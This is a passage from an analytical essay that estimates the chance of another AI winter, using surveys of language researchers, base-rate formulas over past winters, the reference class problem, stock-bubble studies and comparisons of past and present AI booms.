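First publication dates are an imperfect guide to respondents' experience of downturns. Some respondents may have worked in another part of AI before they turned to NLP, or seen a parent or teacher lose a grant. Others had lived through the dot-com crash or the 2008 financial crisis and drawn their own conclusions about booms. NLP's history also differs from that of AI in general. Its clearest loss of funding followed the ALPAC report, nearly two decades before anyone in the sample published, and the 1990s were productive for statistical language research. An older NLP researcher could therefore remember the second winter as a fairly good time.

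Research on investors suggests how much personal experience matters. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock market returns, allowing for age, survey year and differences between households. People who had experienced poor returns over their lives were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Recent returns had the strongest effect, especially on the young.

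Any of these investors could have read about the crash of 1929, but the generations would have differed less if reading about it had affected people as much as living through it. By analogy, researchers who started in the 1980s should have worried most about another winter, and those who had known only the deep learning boom should have worried least.

A long career probably did not make researchers much more likely to expect a winter. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations in their survey between demographic group and answer. None involves a winter, and the tenth is only 0.19. The survey had too few veterans of the 1980s for a firm conclusion, and its oldest group mixes them with people who started in 2008.

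The comparison also needs care because Malmendier and Nagel studied households, which see the market rise and fall every year, whereas AI has had one or two busts in its whole history. They also measured what people did with their own money, while the AI respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement about the next 30 years and had nothing at stake in their answers. These respondents had all chosen to work in the field they were gloomy about, and a student who truly expected half the jobs to disappear within ten years might have chosen another subject. The inherited expectation may therefore have affected what researchers said more than what they did, although nobody seems to have tested this by comparing their answers with their later careers.

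People who did live through the second winter also disagreed about the next one. Mitchell expected the cycle to continue. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in her job applications. Hinton thought the hard times were over, and he had as much experience of them as almost anyone in AI. He was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out, and he kept working on neural networks through the 1990s.

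## Turning past winters into a probability

Mitchell and Hinton lived through the same winter and drew opposite conclusions about the next one. Counting past winters can get around such disagreements, because two people who accept the same list of winters and the same method will get the same probability. The calculation is short, but deciding what to count is hard, and there are very few winters to count.

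### Why forecasters start with past cases

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a textbook on judgement for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he made his own optimistic guess but had not thought to use it. The team finished the book eight years later.

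Kahneman regards the accuracy of Fox's figures as a fluke, but he has a more general argument for the outside view. The team's plan didn't allow for divorces, illnesses or trouble with officials, whereas the other teams' records already included delays from such causes. A forecaster should therefore start from the base rate and adjust it. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the city's average, then go higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. Kahneman's one condition is that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

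Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. AI researchers who bring up the winters do draw on past cases. Their more likely mistake is to give two cases as much weight as they would give a large sample.

Some evidence suggests that base rates improve forecasts. In tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, one university team randomly chose some of its forecasters for up to an hour's training in probability, which included looking for comparable cases. The trained forecasters scored 6 to 12 per cent better each year, and those who reported using comparisons more often did better still. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call the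 second result far from decisive, because forecasters reported their use of comparisons by ticking boxes afterwards. They trained a program to detect comparisons in forecasters' written reasons, and found that the best forecasters used more of them. But the best forecasters also paid more attention to opposing views, so it is hard to say how much the comparisons helped.

Base rates were also easier to find for the tournament questions than they are for AI winters. The questions ran for a few weeks to about a year, and many, such as whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, had plenty of precedents. Only 15 of the 399 questions in a 2019 tournament were about technology. Karvetski and colleagues accept that insight into a particular case will sometimes predict better than a base rate from a crude class of unlike cases.

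The method works best with a long list of past cases, but the list of AI winters has only two entries, and one of them is disputed. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes how the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects and found that planners typically overestimate demand for railways by 51 per cent. Officials used his figures to adjust the estimates for Edinburgh's trams and London's Crossrail. Both still opened about three years late, so even a good reference class does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

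### Counting booms

The simplest estimate of the probability that an AI boom ends in a bust is *s/n*, where *n* is the number of past booms and *s* is the number that ended in a bust. With so few cases, this estimate is a poor guide, because two busts in two booms would imply that the next boom is certain to end in a bust.

The usual remedy is to start with a *uniform prior*, which means treating every bust rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible before looking at the cases. After *s* busts in *n* booms, the probability that the next boom will end in a bust is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With two busts in two booms, this is 75 per cent.

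The formula also gives a range for the true bust rate. After two busts in two booms, the probability that this rate is below *x* is *x*³. Since 0.29³ is about 0.025, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the rate is below 29 per cent. A similar calculation puts the upper limit at about 99 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, which contains the true rate with 95 per cent probability if the assumptions hold, therefore runs from about 29 to 99 per cent and rules out little except that busts are rare.

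Someone who thinks there were two booms but that only the second ended in a general winter should use *s* = 1 and *n* = 2. That gives 2/4, or 50 per cent, with an interval from about 9 to 91 per cent. The formula also gives 50 per cent with no cases at all, when *s* and *n* are both zero, so the forecaster has learned little from the two booms.

The choice of prior matters a great deal with only two booms, though it would hardly matter with two hundred. After two busts in two booms, another common prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, puts the probability of a bust in the next boom at 83 per cent instead of 75.

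### Counting years

A forecast with a date is better based on how often winters have started per year than on the share of past booms that ended badly. That share does not show when a bust will come, so a 75 per cent chance that this boom will end badly is compatible with a bust next spring or in 2060.

Let *k* be the number of winters that have started, *N* the number of years on record and *t* the number of years ahead. If the chance of a winter starting is the same every year, the probability of at least one start in the next *t* years is

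1 − e^(−*kt*/*N*)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. From the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to the survey of language researchers in 2022 is 66 years. Two starts in 66 years is a rate of about 0.03 a year, so a forecaster should expect about 0.30 starts in ten years. The probability of none is e^(−0.30), or about 74 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for at least one. A rougher way to see this is that each year has a 97 per cent chance of passing without a new winter, and 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times is also about 0.74.

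This calculation wrongly includes the years during winters, when another winter could not start. On the usual dates, the two winters lasted six years each, which leaves 54 years. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, accepts only the second winter and thinks it lasted two decades, which would leave 46 years.

| Winters counted | Years on record | Chance of a new winter within 10 years | Within 30 years |
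|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All 66 | 26% | 60% |
| Two | 54, leaving out winters | 31% | 67% |
| One | All 66 | 14% | 37% |
| One | 46, leaving out the winter | 20% | 48% |

Leaving out the winter years raises each ten-year figure by five or six points. Dropping the 1970s winter has a larger effect, nearly halving the figure in the first row.

The figures in all four rows are less precise than they look. If 66-year periods contained only 0.24 winters on average, 2.5 per cent of them would still have two or more by chance. If the average were 7.2, 2.5 per cent would have two or fewer. Any average between these is reasonably compatible with the record, so the 26 per cent figure for 10 years has an interval of about 4 to 67 per cent. For 30 years, the interval is about 10 to 96 per cent.

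The formula also gives a winter the same chance in the second year of a boom as in the fifteenth, whereas someone who thinks a bust is "due" believes that the chance rises as a boom gets older. Two cases cannot settle which is right. On the usual dates, the first boom lasted 18 years and the second seven, so they do not suggest a regular cycle.

The rate may also have changed. *Another AI Winter*, a post written after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, predicted that future cycles would be shorter and stay closer to the long-term trend, because companies learn of their mistakes faster than universities do. If so, downturns will come more often than the old rate implies, but fewer of them will be deep enough to count as winters.

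### Why the survey looks so similar

Counting two past winters gives a 26 per cent chance of another within 10 years and a 60 per cent chance within 30. When Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers in 2022, 30 per cent expected a winter within 10 years and 62 per cent within 30. The similarity alone does not show that the researchers had done this calculation, or had absorbed its answer from the history they were taught.

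But the survey figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every respondent had accepted the two-winter count, each would have put the chance of a winter at 26 per cent within ten years and 60 per cent within 30. None would have agreed that a winter was coming within ten years, and all would have agreed that one was coming within 30, so the survey would have shown 0 and 100 per cent. If they had all accepted the one-winter count, it would have shown 0 per cent for both periods, because both chances would have been below half.

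A close match was not very surprising. The interval around the ten-year figure is wide enough to include almost any share between 4 and 67 per cent, and one of the several defensible ways of counting was likely to give a result near 30. The survey also set a stricter standard for a winter than either past one is known to have met, so the two figures refer to different kinds of event.

The similarity may therefore be a coincidence. A better test would have asked each respondent for the probability of another winter and how many past winters they thought there had been. If past winters shaped their forecasts, respondents who counted two should have given higher probabilities than those who counted one.

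### What a long boom teaches

By 2026, 14 years had passed since AlexNet without another winter. This is weak evidence that the old pattern has broken or that a bust is overdue.

By 2012, the record covered 56 years. Whether it included one winter or two, the next 14 years were more likely than not to pass without a new one starting. With two past winters, the rate was 2/56 a year, so the expected number of starts in those 14 years was one half, and the probability of none was e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. With one past winter, the probability was e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent.

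The absence of a winter since 2012 was slightly more likely at the lower rate, by a ratio of 78 to 61, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 2012 should now give the lower one a probability of about 56 per cent. AI would have to go about 62 years without a winter for the evidence to favour the lower rate by three to one. Extending the two-winter count from 2022 to 2026 lowers the forecast probability of a winter within ten years only from 26 to 25 per cent.

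### Booms that nobody counted

These calculations all assume that the list of past cases is representative. But people often recognise a boom only after it has gone bust, so the list may consist mainly of booms that ended badly. If so, the calculations leave out booms that didn't end in a winter, and overestimate the probability of one. This is the problem of the *missing denominator*.

Financial economists face the same problem when they study bubbles. Greenwood, Shleifer and You point out in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018) that historical accounts typically rely on bubbles that burst and overlook industries whose prices kept rising. One of their examples is American health companies, whose shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year on average for another three years.

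To find the denominator, Greenwood and colleagues looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 such booms. In 21 of them, or 53 per cent, prices fell by at least 40 per cent at some point in the next two years. A crash was therefore much more likely than usual, but nearly half of the booms did not have one.

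In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) counted national stock markets instead and got a much lower figure. In 3,514 yearly records from around the world, he found 58 cases in which a market had at least doubled in a year after inflation. In four of those cases (6.9 per cent), the market lost at least half its value the following year. After five years, ten had lost at least half their value (17.2 per cent) and thirteen had doubled again.

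The gap between 53 and 17 per cent comes partly from the definitions. A single industry is more volatile than a whole market, and a fall of 40 per cent is more common than one of 50 per cent. Neither figure is a base rate for AI winters, since share prices can crash while research continues. But both are much lower than the 100 per cent that comes from counting only the famous bubbles.

The problem remains even with a record more than three times as long as that of AI winters. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) examines 232 years of American share prices and finds only 65 months in which the market had at least doubled over the previous three years. Ten of these were followed by a complete reversal within five years, and seven by another doubling. But the three-year periods overlap, so a single event like the crash of 1929 appears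 many times, and the 17 outcomes may come from one or two episodes. Goetzmann and colleagues warn readers to treat precise odds from such counts as "anecdote, not evidence".

The usual list of AI booms may omit some that did not end in a general winter, such as software agents, the Semantic Web and artificial life. Adding these three makes two busts in five booms, and the formula then gives 3/7, or 43 per cent, instead of 75. The interval is still wide, from about 12 to 78 per cent. If only one of the five booms counts as a bust, the estimate falls to 2/7, or 29 per cent. Whether the three were large enough to belong on the list is debatable, but including them changes the estimate more than anything that has happened in AI since 2012.

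### A boom that has not ended

The present boom is also hard to count. Leaving it out ignores the fact that it has lasted 14 years, but it is too early to count it as a boom without a bust, since it could end next year. A doctor studying survival after an operation has the same problem with patients who are still alive. The operation looks too dangerous if the doctor leaves them out and too safe if the doctor counts them as cured.

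Survival studies usually handle unfinished cases by counting the years each patient has survived so far. For AI, this means dividing the number of busts by the total number of boom years, including those of the current boom. On the usual dates, the first two booms lasted 18 and 7 years. Two busts in 25 years would imply a 55 per cent chance of a bust in the next ten. Adding the 14 years of the current boom, from 2012 to 2026, brings the total to 39 years and lowers the chance to 40 per cent.

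That is still well above 26 per cent, because this count also leaves out the years from 1993 to 2012, when AI was neither in a winter nor in a boom. Leaving them out is reasonable, because funding that has not risen much has less far to fall, and the forecast is for a field that is booming now. But the result depends on when each boom began, and historians choose those dates with hindsight. Someone who rejects the 1970s winter could treat 1956 to 1987 as a single 31-year boom. Adding the present boom gives one bust in 45 boom years, and a 20 per cent chance of another in the next ten years.

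Even with the unfinished boom handled properly, the ten-year estimates therefore range from 14 to 40 per cent before any adjustment for present-day AI. The best reason for using the 26 per cent figure is that it is near the middle of that range.

### Forecasts without a date

Many predictions of a winter give no date. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted its journalist Jeremy Kahn, who saw "a few autumnal signs" in AI and wrote that only time would tell whether they would lead to a freeze lasting a generation or a brief cold snap. That may be sensible advice to investors, but no later event could show it to be wrong, because it is compatible with a bust, a dip or no change.

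A firmer statement, such as "every boom ends", has a similar defect. It can't be proved wrong, because a boom that continues may still end later. It also adds little, since the years formula gives a 78 per cent chance of another winter within a century and 95 per cent within two, even at the lower rate of one winter in 66 years. Someone who thinks a winter is unlikely soon can therefore agree that there will probably be one eventually.

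In March 2023, *The prospect of an AI winter* gave a 5 per cent chance that annual global investment in AI would fall by at least half by 2030, a forecast that anyone can check. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If there is no such fall, the penalty will be 0.05², or 0.0025. If there is one, it will be 0.95², or about 0.90. A forecast of 26 per cent would get a penalty of about 0.07 if there is no such fall and 0.55 if there is.

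A forecast can be ambiguous even when it specifies a date and a threshold. The post notes that corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, one percentage point short of the threshold. This happened in the middle of a boom, and nobody remembers 2015 as an AI winter. The author later admitted that the definition might be too inclusive. If falls like that are fairly common, a base rate taken from the two famous winters will be too low for this forecast.

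### Adding evidence about the present

The base rate is only the start of a forecast, as Kahneman's example of the basketball player's mother shows. The next step is to judge how far the evidence about today's AI should move the forecast from that base rate.

Updating a probability on new evidence is easier with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 26 per cent becomes odds of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if a winter is coming within ten years, divided by the probability of seeing it if one is not. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

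Suppose a forecaster notices that many different kinds of customer are paying for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of booms that collapse within ten years have such a range of customers, as do 80 per cent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, so the odds of a collapse fall from 0.35 to about 0.18, and the probability falls to 15 per cent. Another forecaster might give more weight to how far spending on AI exceeds revenue, and think such a gap twice as likely in booms that collapse as in those that do not. Starting from the same odds of 0.35, that forecaster would raise the probability to 41 per cent.

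| Starting point | Evidence half as likely before a winter | No further evidence | Evidence twice as likely before a winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two past winters | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| One past winter | 8% | 14% | 25% |

Someone who counts one winter and finds the present worrying thus ends up almost exactly where someone who counts two would have started.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI, and two past cases are too few to measure them from. Greenwood and colleagues had 40 booms and could compare those that crashed with those that did not. Rising volatility, new share issues and especially fast gains among younger companies were more common before crashes. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data. That counts against the view that growing revenue makes a boom safe, although a crash in share prices is not the same as an AI winter.

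Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who starts at 26 per cent and then raises the figure because "this is how it went in the 1980s" has used the 1980s in both the base rate and the adjustment. The resemblance should count only if it rests on something specific that would be less common in a boom that lasted, such as products that cost too much to maintain.

The same arithmetic can also be worked backwards from a forecast to show how strong the forecaster's evidence must be. *The prospect of an AI winter* looked about seven years ahead. Two winters in 66 years imply a 19 per cent chance over that period. To lower that to 5 per cent, the author's evidence about AI in 2023 would have to be about 4.5 times as likely if no winter was coming as if one was. If only one past winter is counted, the chance is 10 per cent, and the evidence would have to be only about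 twice as likely.

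## Whether past booms resemble the present one

Counts of past AI booms gave a 14 to 40 per cent chance that another winter will start within ten years. Counts of stock market booms gave crash rates from 7 to 53 per cent. The present boom belongs to every class of booms behind these figures, and the counts give no reason to prefer one class over another. To choose, a forecaster has to ask which past booms ended because of features that the present one shares.

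### One boom, several base rates

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo attended by a thousand people, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1 per cent judging by the whole crowd, 90 per cent judging by the Boy Scouts and 67 per cent judging by the Canadians.

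In this case, the numbers imply that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, nine other Boy Scouts and two other Canadians would have, making eleven people instead of ten. But working that out requires knowing how the groups overlap, and the three percentages don't include that information.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of past cases that still has reliable statistics. This advice helps little with AI, because there have been only two past AI booms by the usual count, and any class big enough for reliable statistics will include booms in things like railways and bicycles.

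In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that probability is always conditional, so an event has no single probability. If so, the chance of a bust given that this is an AI boom and the chance given that it is a boom in building data centres can both be correct, because they answer different questions. Hájek concedes that people still have to decide which answer to act on. For example, a university deciding whether to hire six AI lecturers needs a single forecast.

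Roth and Tolbert think that the problem shrinks when someone makes many forecasts at once. Suppose two programs predict which of a hospital's patients will return within twelve weeks, and they disagree about several hundred of them. After twelve weeks, the results will show that at least one program was wrong about the group, and its makers can correct it. Forecasters of AI winters cannot do this, because they have only one present boom to forecast.

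People weigh past cases by how similar they seem to the present one. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, add that people learn from experience which similarities matter. Suppose a forecaster knows of one boom that ended in a bust and another that lasted. If the first seems three times as relevant as the second, weighting them by similarity gives a 75 per cent chance of another bust. Reversing the weights lowers the chance to 25 per cent.

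Forecasters cannot learn from the two-winter story which weights to use. Both of its booms ended badly, so every weighting gives a bust rate of 100 per cent, and there is no lasting boom to compare them with. To judge whether the present boom resembles past ones, a forecaster needs either a theory of what caused the busts or a larger set of cases.

### The booms side by side

Haigh compared twelve features of old and new AI in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, his February 2025 column for Communications of the ACM. Four had stayed much the same: AI was still hyped, still needed the fastest computers, still covered an arbitrary collection of technologies and still had only a loose connection to human thought. The other eight had changed. For example, AI had gone from mostly academic to mostly commercial, from government to investor funding, and from rare use outside laboratories to wide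 use by large technology companies.

The eight-to-four count is a poor measure of how much has changed, though, because four of the eight changes describe the switch from hand-written rules to neural networks in different words. Haigh also put all of twentieth-century AI in one column, and "government funded" and "rarely applied outside lab" fit the 1960s much better than the 1980s. The table below separates the two booms and includes only features that might explain why a boom ends.

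| | 1960s | 1980s | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Mostly the US military | Companies and investors, with large government programmes | Large technology companies, investors and lenders |
| Number of funders | ARPA reportedly outspent everyone else combined | Several governments and many companies | A few companies do most of the spending, with many investors and lenders behind them |
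| Paying customers | Almost none outside government | Large companies such as DEC | Businesses in most industries, and the general public |
| Cost of upkeep | Small for research programs, but people had to correct machine translations | High, because specialists had to keep rewriting the rules | High in computing and equipment, but spread over many customers |
| Effect of more computing | Small: ten times the speed might add one step to a proof | Programs ran faster, but people still had to write the rules | Large: bigger networks trained on more data have kept improving |
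| Public promises | Human-level machines within a generation | Programs that match specialists at particular jobs | Human-level or superhuman machines within a few years |

The present boom resembles each of the two earlier ones only in part. It has paying customers, like the boom of the 1980s, but its leaders make promises like those of the 1960s. Anyone who thinks the promises matter most is therefore comparing it with the 1960s boom, which may not have ended in a winter, at least in the United States.

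It is also unclear why AI booms should be grouped together. On the page for his *AI History Project*, Haigh writes that there has been "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s, and that the sources of funding and the research questions have changed too. In the 2010s most people who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or deep learning, and they started calling it AI only later. If they had not, few people would now think of expert systems as a precedent for chatbots. But the shared name may itself make the booms more alike. Haigh thinks it makes extravagant claims more plausible, because the public has seen artificial intelligence in so many films, and a habit of making such claims would be a real similarity between booms.

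### Whether AI has always been overhyped

Luke Muehlhauser tested a common reason for discounting today's forecasts, the belief that AI researchers have exaggerated again and again. He read histories of the field and traced famous forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he found only one period of intense hype about human-level machines, from 1956 to about 1973. The hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow jobs. He knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

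Some of the best-known early forecasts were also less extreme than their reputation suggests. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. But he added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he may not have meant human-level intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

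Ordinary researchers were more cautious still. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50. The survey came at the end of the period, when some early optimists may already have changed their minds.

Muehlhauser's collection of forecasts is a weak sample, because 46 of its 65 entries came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. His conclusion about the 1980s is more secure, because the histories and the magazine articles of the time agree with it. The record therefore contains one failure of forecasts about general intelligence and one commercial failure, with different causes. It supports some distrust of confident dates for human-level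 AI, but it gives much less support to the idea that companies will stop paying for AI, since hardly any companies were paying for it in the 1960s.

### Reasons to expect the same ending

The concentration of money is the similarity that ought to worry forecasters most. Haigh thought the early field was vulnerable partly because so few sponsors paid for it. An essay in Fortune (2026) reported projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and various start-ups would spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure for the next few years. That is 2 to 3 per cent of GDP. The seven named companies are also rivals, and each builds partly because the others do. If one decided it had enough data centres, the rest would have less reason to keep building.

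Much of the money in the present boom is borrowed. A company that spends its own profits can wait for a product to make money, but a borrower owes interest on fixed dates. EconoFact recounts that American railway companies in the nineteenth century borrowed heavily to build new lines, until they were selling more bonds than investors wanted. Many railways went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

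The present boom also resembles the 1980s boom technically. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 magazine article in which Minsky and Schank complained that expert systems used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. Much the same is true of neural networks, since back-propagation dates from the 1980s at the latest. If a boom comes from applying an old idea to new machines, progress may slow once people have used up what the machines made possible.

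Companies also keep missing their own deadlines. Beating, a Chinese technology outlet, collected 239 public promises about AI with target years from 1958 onwards for 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"). Of the 124 promises for which it gives outcomes, 13 were kept on time (about one in ten), 5 were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 have not been kept. But Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, and 95 concerned self-driving cars, so the one-in-ten figure partly reflects his record and that of self-driving cars.

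Investors can lose heavily on a technology even if it works as promised. Krugman (2025) describes an earlier boom whose enthusiasts were right about the technology's potential, although shares tied to it lost most of their value. Haigh gives the example of Cisco, a maker of networking equipment that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time he wrote, its sales and profits were higher than they had been then, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies. He concludes that investors in AI "will surely be disappointed" even if the technology works. "Surely" is too strong for a conclusion drawn from a few famous crashes. But the argument is serious, because it allows for any amount of technical progress and so can't be rebutted by listing AI's achievements.

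### Reasons to expect a different one

Upkeep is the best-documented cause of the 1980s collapse, and it differs greatly between that boom and the present one. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook account that the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. If a full-time maintainer cost $150,000, the figure used above for DEC, DuPont lost money on the average system unless one person could maintain more than one. The maker of a language model, like the makers of the neural networks on phones, can spread the cost of upkeep over all its customers.

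More computing power also helps AI more than it used to. Faster machines could not save the theorem provers of the 1960s from the combinatorial explosion or write an expert system's rules, but neural networks have improved as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. Haigh, who is no enthusiast, wrote that in the 2010s the surprises in AI began to come "on the upside". In the same column, he argued that chatbots only fake reasoning. His evidence was that ChatGPT gave the usual answer to a famous puzzle even after he had changed the puzzle to make that answer wrong, but later models have made his judgement out of date.

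Progress through computing makes a loss of funding less likely, since funders can see results, but more damaging to research if it happens. When grants became scarce around 1990, someone working on Bayesian networks could carry on with a workstation and a university salary. Research that depends on ever larger machines cannot continue on so little money.

The evidence on revenue is good so far but not conclusive. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They write that past busts came after companies had built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies have not yet done. But to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year, to about 2.7 times its current level.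 Some infrastructure revenue may also come from AI start-ups that rent computers with their investors' money, and that revenue would disappear in a bust, when the data centres' owners needed it.

Judged by what could end it, the present boom looks quite like the railway boom and rather unlike the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. It has most of the weaknesses of a debt-financed building programme but few of the specific weaknesses that ended the expert-systems boom.

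### What two cases can teach

Organisations often have to learn from very few events. A company may go through only one large merger, and an airline may never have a crash. *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, a 1991 paper by March, Sproull and Tamuz, describes two ways to learn more in such cases. One is to study the event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to also study events that nearly happened, or that could have, as when airlines investigate near collisions.

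Neither method produces a frequency. Someone who studies one merger for a year still has one merger. But the study may reveal how a merger goes wrong, and that is useful in a merger of a different size in another industry. The two AI busts, real or supposed, are worth more when studied in this way than when counted. They reveal at least four things that can go wrong:

- **A large sponsor changes its priorities for reasons of its own.** Congress restricted military research during the Vietnam War, whatever AI was achieving. The equivalent today would be a fall in a technology company's main business, such as advertising, that forced it to cut its spending on AI.
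- **A product costs more to keep useful than it saves.** This happened with machine translation and with many expert systems. The thing to measure now is how much customers spend on people who check and correct what AI produces.
- **Cheaper machines overtake expensive ones.** Workstations did this to Lisp machines. Data centre owners face a similar danger if their chips lose most of their value before they have repaid the loans that bought them.
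- **Customers cannot find people who know how to use the product.** Schank warned of this in 1984. A sign of it today would be companies that buy AI, fail to fit it into their work and let the contract lapse.

Two cases are enough to prove that such things can happen, but not to show how often they do or whether one of them alone is enough to end a boom.

March and colleagues also warn that people can draw opposite lessons from a near miss. When two aircraft almost collide, one investigator will conclude that the system is dangerous and another that its safeguards work. AI has had a near miss of this kind. Beating cites Stanford figures showing that private investment in AI worldwide fell 28 per cent, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. These figures fit two explanations. Perhaps one more bad year would have brought a winter, and ChatGPT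 happened to arrive in time. Or perhaps AI had become useful enough to get through rising interest rates and a crash in technology shares.

A group's agreement on an interpretation also doesn't make it correct, and March and colleagues treat agreement and accuracy as separate aims that may conflict. The two-winter story, for example, gave researchers a shared lesson about exaggeration long before anyone had checked whether funding fell in the 1970s.

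### Larger samples

There have been so few AI booms that the obvious way to enlarge the sample is to add booms in other technologies. Any such sample needs a rule for which booms to include, and that rule affects the answer.

The Gartner hype cycle, the curve that Kautz showed his students, is the best-known general claim about technology booms. Gartner publishes a chart each year that places new technologies along the curve, so their progress can be checked against it. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, did this in 2016 with the charts from 2000 onwards, in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. He found that more than 50 technologies had appeared for a single year and then vanished, and that only a handful had moved along the curve as the theory predicts. *The Economist* found much the same in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole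 cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. The charts are poor data, because Gartner's analysts choose the technologies, rename them from year to year and place them on the curve by judgement. However, these flaws favour the theory, and the charts still give it little support.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch chose their cases more carefully in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They started with 88 major technologies from about 150 years and asked which had produced a bubble. Most lists of manias leave out the technologies that didn't, so they can't show how often bubbles occur. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that bubbles were more likely when four conditions held: people were very unsure how the technology would make money, inexperienced investors were in the market, investors could buy shares in companies that did nothing else, and the technology made a good story.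 Modern AI probably meets all four, especially since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The weakness of the method is that historians judge how uncertain a technology's prospects were, or how good a story it made, after they know how it ended. Bubbles here are also defined by a rise and fall in share prices, so AI could have one without a winter.

William Gildea's count is larger and covers booms more like the present one. He studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, such as tracks, factories or power stations. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Warren and Gildea write that AI shares two traits with past busts: investors can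 buy shares in companies that do only AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is funding the construction.

By coincidence, the simplest formula also gave three in four for two busts in two AI booms, but with an interval from 29 to 99 per cent. With 150 busts in 200 booms, the interval would run only from about 69 to 81 per cent if the booms were independent of one another. They probably were not, because a general crash can end several booms at once, and counting each as a separate case makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The share of busts may also be too high because booms that did not end in a bust were left out of the count.

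Even a perfect count would apply to AI only as a building programme. AI is also a kind of software, and software companies can boom without tracks or power stations, so the reference class problem arises again. Gildea's class is still the best of the large ones for judging whether investors in data centres will lose money, because its booms share with the present one the features that make those investors vulnerable, and because it includes booms that lasted.

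### Money that moves between kinds of AI

Beating instead stayed within AI and divided it into fifteen waves, among them expert systems, speech recognition, computer vision, self-driving cars and large language models. It took its 914 companies from industry rankings, stock exchange lists, registers of failed companies and research reports, and recorded 1,742 funding rounds and valuations. It could compare a wave's funding with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of them, or one in six, funding fell by more than half.

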